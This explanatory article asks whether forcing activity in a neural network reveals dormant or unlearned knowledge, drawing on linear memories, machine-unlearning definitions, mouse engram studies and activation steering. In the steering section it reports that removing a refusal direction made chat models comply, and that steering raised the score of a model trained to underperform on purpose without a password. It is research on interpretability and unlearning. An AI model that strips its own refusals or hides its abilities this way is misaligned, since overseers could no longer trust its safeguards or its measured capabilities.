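# Whether forcing a neural network's stored traces into activity reveals dormant or unlearned knowledge

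## What is a stored trace, and what would it mean to reveal one?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is trained to continue text and learns many facts in the process, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Learning a fact leaves a lasting change in the weights, rather than an entry in a list of facts, and that change is the fact's *trace*. A *cue* is an ordinary input that would normally lead the model to produce the fact, such as the question "What is the capital of France?"

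When a model fails to answer, someone who sees only the question and the reply cannot tell whether the trace is missing or just inaccessible. The difference matters when people ask companies to remove private data and copyrighted books from trained models, because a model may still store material that it no longer outputs. Researchers therefore read the model's internal activity, retrain the model slightly, or use *forced activation*, which means setting or changing the internal activity directly instead of through an ordinary input. Neuroscientists had earlier done something similar to mice, switching on the cells that an experience had changed and watching whether the animal behaved as if it remembered.

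Forcing stored traces into activity is meant to reveal *dormant knowledge*, which is content that the weights hold but ordinary cues do not bring out. However, an intervention strong enough to make the network produce an answer may also be strong enough to supply that answer itself. Output is *revealed content* if it depends on a trace that was in the weights before the intervention, and *inserted content* if its information came from the intervention.

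### Weights, activations and neurons

Weights normally stay fixed while a model runs. Activations are the numbers that the network computes for each input and then discards. A trace is stored in the weights, but forcing and reading both work on activations. These methods therefore show what the weights do with a given internal state, and researchers have to infer the trace from that.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer reads each token's vector and adds to it. This vector is called the *residual stream*, and the newsletter Understanding AI likens it to a running total. Inside a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each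 token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with an output vector for each possible next token by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single unit in the middle of an MLP, whose output is one number. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. For this reason, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats each neuron as a small built-in push in a set direction. The size of the push depends on the input, while its direction is part of the weights.

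In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over neurons, Σ ReLU(x·k_i) v_i, omitting a constant. Here x is the incoming vector, k_i is the pattern neuron i responds to (its key), v_i is the fixed vector it adds (its value), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron, so it came from their combination.

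A fact therefore usually depends on several neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in unrelated contexts, both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The spread has limits, though. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model at every step, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

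### Five reasons for a missing answer

A model that cannot name the author of an obscure novel may never have stored the fact, because the name never appeared in its training data or appeared once and left no usable mark. Or the trace may exist but the model may fail to retrieve it, because the training text always went from author to title and the question goes from title to author. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), named for this contrast, attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's factual errors to facts that the model had encoded but failed to recall.

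A third possibility is *suppression*, in which the trace remains but something blocks its expression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, notes that suppression can act on the input, on the hidden state or on the scores from which the model picks its next word. Later training or a partly effective attempt at removal may also have weakened the trace until rival answers outscore it. Or the trace may have been removed from the weights altogether, which is *deletion*.

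These cases can occur together, so a trace in a real model may be both weak and partly blocked. They are easiest to tell apart in a memory small enough to work through by hand.

### A linear memory, worked through

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, describe a fact as a mapping from a key to a value, with "France" as the key and "Paris" as the value. Let k₁ be the vector for France and v₁ the vector for Paris, k₂ the vector for Japan and v₂ the vector for Tokyo, and so on for n countries. All the vectors have length 1. Any two different keys stand at right angles, and so do any two different values (mathematicians call such a set orthonormal). The memory is a single table of weights:

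W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

Each term v_i k_iᵀ is a matrix. Applied to an input x, it measures how much of k_i the input contains and returns that much of v_i. The cue k₁ therefore gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + … = v₁,

since the first dot product is 1 and all the others are 0. To turn this output into a word, take its dot product with every value vector. The highest score wins, provided that it reaches one half; below that the network stays silent. The threshold stands in for the noise and competition that a faint answer would meet in a real model.

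We can silence Paris in four ways. The first is an output filter, the matrix I − v₁v₁ᵀ (I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged), which removes any vector's component along v₁. The memory still produces v₁, but the filter turns it into zero. The second is an input gate, I − k₁k₁ᵀ, which turns the question k₁ into zero before it reaches the memory. Both leave W intact, and the question about Japan still yields Tokyo.

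Deleting the fact about France means replacing W with W − v₁k₁ᵀ. This leaves the sum from the second term on, which is exactly the matrix we would have if that fact had never been stored. Weakening the fact means subtracting only nine tenths of its term, which gives W − 0.9·v₁k₁ᵀ. The cue k₁ then returns 0.1·v₁, which is below the threshold, but a cue ten times as strong, 10k₁, returns v₁ in full.

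Multiplying out the filter and the gate gives a result that is easy to overlook:

(I − v₁v₁ᵀ)W = W(I − k₁k₁ᵀ) = W − v₁k₁ᵀ

The filtered network, the gated network and the network with the deleted pair give the same output for every possible input, so no question can tell them apart. They differ only internally, where suppression leaves the block and the memory as separate parts. Multiplying the two matrices together and keeping only the product would turn suppression into deletion.

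An experimenter can intervene inside the network in three ways. She can force k₁ into the memory after the gate, ask the ordinary question and read the hidden product (the vector that leaves W before any filter acts on it), or add v₁ to the output after the filter. In the table below, the question in the "not cued" row is a vector at right angles to every key.

| State of the network | Ordinary question | k₁ forced in behind the gate | Hidden product read during the ordinary question | v₁ added to the output |
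|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and working | Paris | Paris | v₁ | Paris |
| Never stored | silence | silence | 0 | Paris |
| Stored, not cued | silence | Paris | 0 | Paris |
| Blocked by the input gate | silence | Paris | 0 | Paris |
| Blocked by the output filter | silence | silence | v₁ | Paris |
| Weakened to a tenth | silence | silence; Paris if forced at ten times the strength | 0.1·v₁ | Paris |
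| Deleted | silence | silence | 0 | Paris |

Forcing the key k₁ bypasses an input gate, but an output filter still removes whatever the memory returns. Reading the hidden product finds Paris before an output filter removes it, but finds nothing behind an input gate, because the question never reached the memory. A null result from either method alone is therefore weak evidence that the trace is gone. Forcing k₁ and then reading the hidden product detects the trace in both cases.

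Adding v₁ produces Paris in every row, even in the network that never learned the pair, because v₁ itself stands for Paris. The result therefore gives no information about the memory. Forcing k₁ does, because k₁ stands for France and contains nothing about Paris, so if Paris comes out, the link between the two must have been in W. The vectors that experimenters add inside a language model rarely contain only the cue or only the answer, which is why tests for inserted content exist.

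The rows for "never stored" and "deleted" are identical because the two matrices are the same, so no further test would distinguish them. Only a record of how the network was produced could. A faint answer is also ambiguous, because an intact memory given a poor cue, 0.1·k₁, returns 0.1·v₁, and so does the weakened memory given a perfect cue. A faint answer therefore shows that the trace is weak only if the cue is known to be good.

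### Where real models depart from the example

Treating the keys as being at right angles is a simplification. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the France example, splits what a memory returns into a signal, which comes from the fact in question, and cross-talk, which comes from all the other facts whose keys overlap with the cue. Suppose that the keys for France and Japan overlap a little, with k₁·k₂ = 0.2. Given the cue for France, the intact memory returns v₁ + 0.2·v₂, and the network outputs Paris. When the France pair is weakened to a tenth of its strength, the memory returns 0.1·v₁ + 0.2·v₂, which is too weak to produce an answer. Making the cue ten times stronger turns that into v₁ + 2·v₂, and the network outputs Tokyo. It would also output Tokyo if the France pair were gone entirely. A stronger cue scales up the cross-talk along with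 the signal, so a strong intervention can produce a confident answer that is neither the lost fact nor anything the experimenter put in.

Garcia and colleagues also define a fact as stored if, given its key, the memory's output scores higher on the right value than on any other. The margin is the gap between the right value's score and a rival's. By this standard, the weakened memory with right-angled keys still stores Paris, with a margin of 0.1. A transformer needs more than a positive margin, because the MLP receives a noisy version of the key from attention. When they put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer, the MLP stored all its facts as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until that margin was well above zero. This is the weakened case in a working network, where the MLP stores facts that the transformer cannot reliably use.

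Although an MLP is not linear, Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP of the usual kind can be rewritten exactly as a linear memory that acts on transformed inputs. Their proof does not show that training stores each fact as a separate term that could be subtracted. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) showed that shallow transformers can store facts in such memories at close to the best possible rate, but did not settle how far larger models do the same.

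### Unlearning, and why silence is not enough

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the *forget set*. The obvious way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data. That usually takes too much compute, so unlearning methods edit the existing model, and a retrained model serves as the standard of comparison.

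Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on the overuse of the term, set the definition out formally. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so retraining on D without F yields a whole distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the edited model follows that same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. One common version demands that for every set S of possible results,

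Pr[edited model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged, where ε and δ are small numbers. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) recasts the idea as a game borrowed from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

In the linear memory, W − v₁k₁ᵀ passes exactly, because building the memory without France gives the same matrix. The version with a tenth of the trace left over fails. The gated and filtered networks pass if the adversary can only ask questions, but fail if the adversary can also inspect their parts. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured on either the parameters or the behaviour, so the strength of an unlearning claim depends on how much access the tester had.

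A real model that refuses to answer often fails even the behavioural comparison, because the retrained model may well answer. If two documents state that Paris is the capital of France and the forget set contains only one, the retrained model can still learn the fact from the other, so a model that refuses the question matches it less closely. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, similarly point out that a retrained model can get forgotten examples right by generalising from similar ones. The definition covers only the *additional* knowledge that training on the forget set produced.

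A model can also stop answering questions from the forget set while keeping much of that data's effect. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning without permission and must later make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the data would lack the skill, an unlearned model should lack it too, even if the loss is unwelcome.

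They complain that much of the literature omits this comparison. Papers count a model as having forgotten when it stops producing reference answers, so a method designed to block answers scores well. WMDP, a widely used test, measures how far accuracy falls on questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, without comparing the result to a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues would call such work suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on its aim, and keep "machine unlearning" for claims about retraining. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) had already warned that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what the methods can do for legal compliance.

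Researchers who agree on the problem still define "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues use the word for the removal of specific examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is only a sample, and the standard for success is then a model retrained without *any* example of it. For the question of traces, the two definitions are close, since both compare a model with what it would have been like without the data and differ over how much data to leave out.

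Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject the standard itself. They would instead certify that a model gives acceptable answers on retained data and fails on forgotten data, each with its own minimum probability. They point out that closeness in weights guarantees little about behaviour. Flipping the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers moved the weights by 2% or less, but accuracy fell by between 12% and 82%. They also cite a theorem that, under certain conditions, a model's owner can forge a training record that omits the forgotten data but has exactly the same weight updates as a run that used them. This is a harder form of the problem with the two identical rows of the table, which is that a model's weights do not show how it was trained.

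Alkhatib and colleagues' remaining objection is that a retrained model may still do what the user complained about. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures, for example, drew SpongeBob SquarePants on request. Retraining is plainly the wrong remedy for a rights holder who wants no such pictures, and they are right that a guarantee about outputs would serve better. But they accept that the origin of a model's knowledge needs separate work on its parameters, and the search for dormant knowledge is about origin. A certificate based on outputs would be the same for gated, filtered and emptied memories, although the gated and filtered ones still contain Paris.

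## What happened when stored memories were switched on in brains?

Attempts to force stored memories into activity began with human patients. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy in Montreal. He kept them awake and stimulated the exposed brain with an electrode to find out which tissue he could safely remove. When he stimulated the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, some patients heard a familiar song or saw a scene that seemed to come from their own past. Penfield concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of conscious experience and that the electrode had replayed part of it.

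Such experiences were rare. In the full series, which Penfield and Phanor Perot published in 1963, 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield had stimulated reported one. The psychologists Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus reexamined the evidence in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980). They argued that many of the reports looked like reconstructions, which patients could have put together during surgery from fragments of memory and passing thoughts, much as people do in dreams.

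The current might therefore have revealed a memory or prompted the patient to invent one. Penfield also could not select the cells of one particular memory, since current spreads through the tissue under the electrode. Experiments on mice deal with both problems, because the experimenters decide what the animal learns and mark the cells that are active while it learns.

### Tagging cells during learning

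The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word *engram* in the early twentieth century for the lasting change an experience leaves in the brain. Neuroscientists now use it for the group of cells that an experience changed and whose later activity supports recall. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023) lists the usual criteria: the cells are active during learning, they change physically, they become active again at recall, and recall depends on them or occurs when they fire. In most studies, cells must meet at least two of these criteria.

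Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, were the first to show that making such cells fire is enough to produce the behaviour that goes with a memory. They studied freezing, when a mouse stands completely still in a place where it has received electric shocks to the feet. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2–4% of the main cells are active in any one place and different places activate different cells.

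The tagging method relies on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on after a burst of activity. In the mice used, a cell that switches on c-fos also makes a protein called tTA. A virus, injected beforehand, brings in the gene for channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it, and tTA turns this gene on. The drug doxycycline, mixed into the food, prevents tTA from turning the gene on, so the experimenters can control when cells are tagged by changing the diet.

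The mice first got used to chamber A while eating doxycycline. They then went without the drug for two days and received shocks in chamber B, so that the cells active there made channelrhodopsin. Back on the drug, they returned to chamber A, where an optical fibre sent pulses of blue light into the dentate gyrus for three minutes at a time.

The light had almost no effect before training. After training, the mice froze for about 15% of the time while it was on, compared with roughly 60% for mice that return to the place where they were shocked. The method accounted for part of this gap. Shortening the tagging window to one day left fewer irrelevant cells tagged and raised freezing to about 25%, and stimulating both sides of the brain instead of one raised it to about 35%.

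Three comparison groups showed no such increase in freezing. The first group had the same training, but their cells made only a fluorescent protein, so the light and the surgery cannot explain the freezing. The second group visited chamber B without receiving shocks, yet had just as many tagged cells. For the third group, Liu and colleagues tagged the cells active in a harmless chamber, C, and gave the shocks in B after tagging had ended. These mice had a fear memory, but activating the cells for C did not trigger it.

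Activating the tagged cells with light is like forcing the key for France into the linear memory. The cells represent chamber B, and the light carries no information about a shock. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that the dentate gyrus stores only the place, and that fear arises when its signal reaches the amygdala, where training has linked it to the shock. If the mouse freezes, its brain must already have contained that link.

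### When the ordinary cue fails

The same laboratory, led by Susumu Tonegawa at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then applied the method to amnesia. Immediately after the shocks, the researchers injected mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which long-term memories were thought to need. A day later, the treated mice froze far less in the training chamber than mice injected with salt water. The next day, in another chamber, shining light on the tagged cells made the two groups freeze equally. On the third day, the treated mice again froze little in the training chamber.

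The tagged cells of the amnesic mice lacked the stronger synapses, and the extra spines on which synapses sit, that such cells normally gain. But they were still preferentially connected to tagged cells in the next part of the hippocampus. The laboratory proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that strong synapses let ordinary cues reach it. In a further control, the researchers disrupted another part of the hippocampus *during* training, so the mice never encoded the event properly. Light on the tagged cells then produced no recall, which matches the "never stored" row of the table in the previous section.

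How much of a memory survives depends on how thoroughly protein synthesis is blocked. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave some mice anisomycin alone and others anisomycin plus a second inhibitor, cycloheximide. Mice on anisomycin alone still froze when light drove the connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala, but mice on both drugs did not. The same laboratory had already abolished light-driven recall by blocking protein synthesis for six hours, in *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*. According to Kim and colleagues, that work showed that one dose of anisomycin stops the synapses between engram cells from growing but mostly lets them form, while the longer blockade prevents both. They suspect that the two drugs together also prevent both, although they did not examine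 the synapses. If so, the earlier amnesic mice would have had a weakened trace, and the mice on both drugs one that hardly formed.

Others accept that the anisomycin mice had a retrieval problem but explain it differently. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, dispute that the missing synaptic changes cause it. A modelling preprint, *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall*, attributes the problem to inhibitory cells that an incoming signal excites along with its target, a mechanism that would resemble an input gate.

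Disease can produce the same pattern. Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer’s*, studied mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's. At seven months, the mice remembered a shock after an hour but not after a day. Shining light on the tagged cells made these mice freeze as much as healthy ones, but they still froze less than healthy mice when later returned to the training chamber without the light, even after several rounds of light.

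Roy and colleagues then used rapid light pulses to strengthen the synapses that lead into the tagged cells from the entorhinal cortex, the main input to the hippocampus. Ordinary recall returned and lasted for at least six days after training. Killing the tagged cells reduced recall again. A researcher at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's research, that early Alzheimer's in people sets in only after neurodegeneration has begun, so these mice do not model it. The objection weakens the medical conclusion but not the finding that these mice had a memory they could not retrieve.

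Ordinary forgetting can also leave a usable trace. Mice that learn to fear a chamber at 17 days of age forget it within about a week, whereas adults remember. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) tagged cells at 17 days and activated them with light at 63 days, when the mice were adults. Mice that had been shocked in the chamber froze, but mice that had visited it at the same age without shocks did not, although they had equally many tagged cells. The light also activated a similar number of hippocampal cells in both groups, but more amygdala cells in the mice that had been shocked.

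Some forgotten memories may never have been strong enough to last. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (Wally, Nomoto and colleagues, 2022), mice explored two objects for six minutes. Half an hour later they noticed if one object had moved, but a day later they did not. Activating the cells tagged during the six minutes restored their preference for the moved object at one day, while activating cells tagged during a different event had no effect. A second six-minute session produced a lasting memory if it came within three days of the first, but not if it came six days later. Early artificial networks showed a comparable advantage when they relearned something they had lost.

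*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent case. The experimenters let a mouse meet a stranger, then kept the mouse awake for six hours. The next day it still investigated the stranger more than its cagemate, as if it had never met the stranger. When the experimenters used light to activate the tagged cells five to ten minutes before the test, the mouse gave both animals equal attention, which counts as recognition. Light did not have this effect in mice without working channelrhodopsin.

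This measure is weaker than freezing, because anything that reduces a mouse's interest in strangers would look like memory. That is less likely here because Sarma and colleagues also report that they could retrieve individual social memories selectively. They restored recognition with roflumilast too, a drug that acts throughout the body, given half an hour before a test. The drug could not have supplied information about which mouse the animal met five days earlier, so if the equal attention really was recognition, that information came from the brain.

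### Memories that experimenters made

The same equipment can also implant a false memory. In *Implanting false memories*, an annotated edition of a 2013 paper, Ramirez describes how the MIT group let mice explore chamber A, where nothing bad happened, and tagged the active cells in the dentate gyrus. The next day, the group shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to activate the tagged cells. The mice later froze in A, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third chamber. Mice shocked without the light did not freeze in A, and neither did mice whose tagged cells contained only a fluorescent protein.

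The false memory was hard to tell from a real one. Recalling it activated the amygdala, as recalling a real fear did, and the mice actively avoided the place in a separate test. Activating the cells for A in another chamber made the mice freeze about 25% of the time. This freezing counts as revealed content under the definition used here, because the trace was in the brain before the test. Forced activation can therefore show that a trace exists without showing that the remembered event happened.

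The result also depended on the brain region: the procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where about 30% of the active cells were the same in two chambers, compared with roughly 1% in the dentate gyrus. The overlap may help explain the failure, because light on the cells for one chamber would also activate many cells for the other. Keys that are not at right angles produce similar cross-talk.

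*Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience* (Vetere et al., 2019) went further by leaving out the real event altogether. The researchers used light to activate the nerve input that normally responds to one particular smell in mice, while also stimulating pathways that signal reward or punishment. The mice smelled nothing and received no shock. When they later encountered the real smell, they approached or avoided it, depending on which pathway had been stimulated. The intervention had supplied the smell, its value and the link between them.

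Some experiments mix old memories with new learning. Power and colleagues wanted to restore the forgotten infant memory permanently, so they activated the cells tagged in infancy while giving the adult mice new shocks in another chamber. The mice then froze in the chamber they had known at 17 days old. Power and colleagues call this reinstating a lost memory. The mice had recovered their infant memory of the place, but their fear came at least partly from the adult shocks.

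### How to tell retrieval from creation

Most of these cases differ in what happened while the light was on. In Ramirez's experiment, the mice received light and shocks together, so their brains could link the two. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the light came without shocks, so the test gave the mice no reason to start fearing chamber B. Freezing also stayed at about the same level over five days of testing, when it should have increased if the light had been building up the fear.

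The unshocked mice are the decisive control because they received the same light on equally many tagged cells and differed only in what they had learned. They can't rule out that a frightened animal reacts to any disturbance, so another control drives cells tagged in a different chamber in mice that do have a fear memory. This shows that the response belongs to a particular trace. A control with only a fluorescent protein is much weaker because it leaves open whether driving *any* cells would have worked.

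A remaining objection is that stimulation also changes the brain's overall excitability. Guskjolen and Cembrowski review evidence that the neurons most ready to fire during learning are the most likely to join an engram, so the tagged cells may be unusually good at exciting the rest of the network. But cells in the unshocked mice were tagged in the same way, and stimulating them did not cause freezing.

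Two experiments make general arousal a poor explanation of light-driven recall. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, stimulated randomly labelled cells in regions that hold engrams and saw no freezing. In the Alzheimer's mice, applying the strengthening pulses to a large share of the entorhinal inputs, instead of only those from tagged cells, did not restore memory.

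Stimulation could still amplify a trace that is too faint for everyday use, just as a cue ten times stronger retrieved Paris from the weakened memory. This would reveal stored content, but we could infer little from it about how strong the trace normally is.

Tags are also imprecise, because a tagging window of hours or days catches cells that responded to unrelated events, as Guan, Jiang and colleagues (2016) point out in *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory*. Researchers disagree on what makes a cell an engram cell, according to Bai, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, and different marker genes may pick out different cells.

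A single tagged group of cells holds only part of a memory. The brain-wide study found that 117 of 247 regions probably contained part of the engram for a single fear memory, and that activating several groups at once produced stronger recall than activating fewer. Stimulating the dentate gyrus with light is therefore a partial and rather unnatural cue, and when it fails to produce recall, the trace may still exist elsewhere.

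### What carries over to artificial networks

The comparison groups in these experiments have counterparts in work on language models. Unshocked mice correspond to a *never-trained control*, a comparable model that was never trained on the content but receives the same intervention. Activating the cells for another chamber corresponds to forcing the internal state for an unrelated fact into the model.

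Some of this work is easier in a model than in a mouse. Synapses can change whenever neurons fire, so stimulating them with light may itself teach the mouse something, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while an experimenter changes its activations. The experimenter can also copy the model and try every intervention on identical weights. And a model can produce a name or a date, which is far more specific than freezing, since a mouse that freezes might remember the chamber in detail or feel only a vague dread.

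Finding the trace is much harder in a language model than in a mouse. In mice, researchers tag the cells that are active while the animal learns, so they don't need to know what the cells' activity means. They usually study a language model after its training is over, and there is normally no record of which neurons were active when it learned a particular fact. The model may have learned that fact from many scattered passages, each of which slightly changed a huge number of weights. Even with a record, later training may have changed what those neurons do.

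Researchers working on language models therefore have to locate the trace afterwards, often by giving the model text about the subject and comparing its activations. A vector built this way may contain the answer itself, as v₁ did in the linear memory. The blue light used in mouse experiments does not contain the answer, so those experiments can rely on control groups. Experiments on language models also have to test what the vector contains.

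## How is activity forced inside a language model?

An experimenter who runs a language model on her own hardware can pause it between two layers, change the numbers in the residual stream, and let the remaining layers run on the result. Each way of doing this can be written in one line, but it is hard to choose which values to insert.

### Adding, removing and copying

Activation steering is the simplest operation:

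h ← h + αv

Steering adds αv to h, where h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets the strength. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but in a two-entry example where h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 2, the later layers receive (5, 4).

A vector added at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can combine it with stored traces. If it is added just before the output, it acts almost directly on the scores for the next word, much like adding v₁ after the filter in the linear memory. The token position also matters, since a vector added at the end of a question affects the next word directly and later words through attention. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, add the vector only at tokens the model generates, not in the prompt.

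The counterpart of steering removes a direction:

h ← h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how much of that direction is in h, and the formula subtracts that much, so (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The output filter in the linear memory used this calculation to hide Paris, but experimenters can also use it to remove a block. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models associated with refusing requests. When they removed it, the models complied. Removing a direction raises less suspicion than adding one that the intervention supplied the content, because a refusal direction contains none of what the model then produces.

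Experimenters can also switch off individual neurons. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses mean ablation, because zero ablation may put the network into a state it never enters on ordinary text.

Patching copies a state from one run of the model into another:

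h(run B) ← h(run A), at a chosen layer and token

A grammar test that Arora and colleagues use includes the inputs "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". An experimenter can copy the model's internal state at "parent" into the run on "The parents". If this changes the output from "are" to "is", the copied state must encode whether the noun is singular. Looking for a lost fact this way requires a run in which the relevant state occurs. If the fact is that Paris is the capital of France, a state copied from the word "France" acts as a cue, but one copied from the moment before the model outputs "Paris" may already contain the answer.

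### Where the vector comes from

Early researchers built steering vectors from very little material, as Mack and Turner (2024) recount in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector step by step to make a chosen sentence more probable, until the model reproduced it. The experimenter has to know the whole sentence beforehand, and such vectors can make a model output almost any text, so success is poor evidence that the model held a stored trace of the sentence.

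In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Other groups soon replaced the single pair with whole datasets, which gives the difference of means:

v = (average h over prompts with the property) − (average h over prompts without it)

Features that the two sets share, such as format and length, largely cancel out. In the version from *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), the model first answers prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that suppress it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or do not fit the intended behaviour, and the researchers average the activations over the rest.

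To build a steering vector, the experimenter needs prompts that differ in the content she is looking for. These are easy to write if the content is a cheerful tone, but harder if it is a forgotten fact, because prompts that state the fact will put it into the vector. Some unlearning researchers therefore build vectors from anonymised questions.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) provides a ready-made stock of directions. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature f has a strength z_f and a direction d_f, and the rebuilt activation is a constant plus the sum of all the z_f d_f. To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one feature to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reproduce. Everything except the chosen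 feature cancels, which leaves

h ← h + (α − z_f)d_f

Setting a feature to α is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the input. If the feature was already stronger than α, setting it to α weakens it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a fixed amount of d_f to avoid this.

With an SAE, the experimenter needs to recognise a feature for the right subject but does not need to know the answer. The main weakness is that training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations on ordinary text, so it may leave out features that matter only in unusual situations, as Mack and Turner point out. The missing features could easily include those for dormant knowledge.

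SAE features also had a poor reputation for steering after AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that asking for a topic in the prompt worked much better. Jørgensen and Hansen improved on the benchmark's SAE results by matching features to labelled data and tuning the steering strength for each feature, but they still could not fully match prompting. Steering is useful mainly when a plain request fails to get the content out.

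Steering with a single neuron requires no extra network, because the neuron's output vector is already part of the weights. The experimenter can use that vector as v without writing any examples, and Shone and Dunlap found that such vectors steer about as well as trained ones. The *Neuron Persona Library* website gives the results for all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, pushed up and then down one at a time while the model answered "Who are you?". About 4% of the replies were claims to be someone or something other than an AI, including "I am a smallpox virus." A direction taken from the weights can therefore produce a fluent statement that is clearly not a memory.

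Mack and Turner's own method requires the least prior knowledge, because the experimenter names no target at all. They add a vector at an early layer and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximise

Σ ‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖, with the length of v fixed at R,

where the sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. Their reasoning is that a small push with large later effects has probably found a direction that the network itself uses. Random vectors of the same length usually change little more than the wording. Many of the optimised vectors do no better, so someone still has to read the outputs and pick out the interesting ones.

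One vector, optimised on a single arithmetic problem, made the small model Qwen-1.8B write out its reasoning step by step. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. One fixed vector could not have contained the answers to all those problems, so the ability to solve them must have come from the weights. In a later comment, Mack reported a similar gain on a model trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a vector raised that model's score on the MATH test from 3% to 23%.

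### How researchers locate a trace

Steering can work even when no one knows where a fact is stored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore treats localisation, the search for where a model represents something, as a separate task. A search for a lost fact should combine the two, because steering in the wrong place reveals little about the fact's stored trace.

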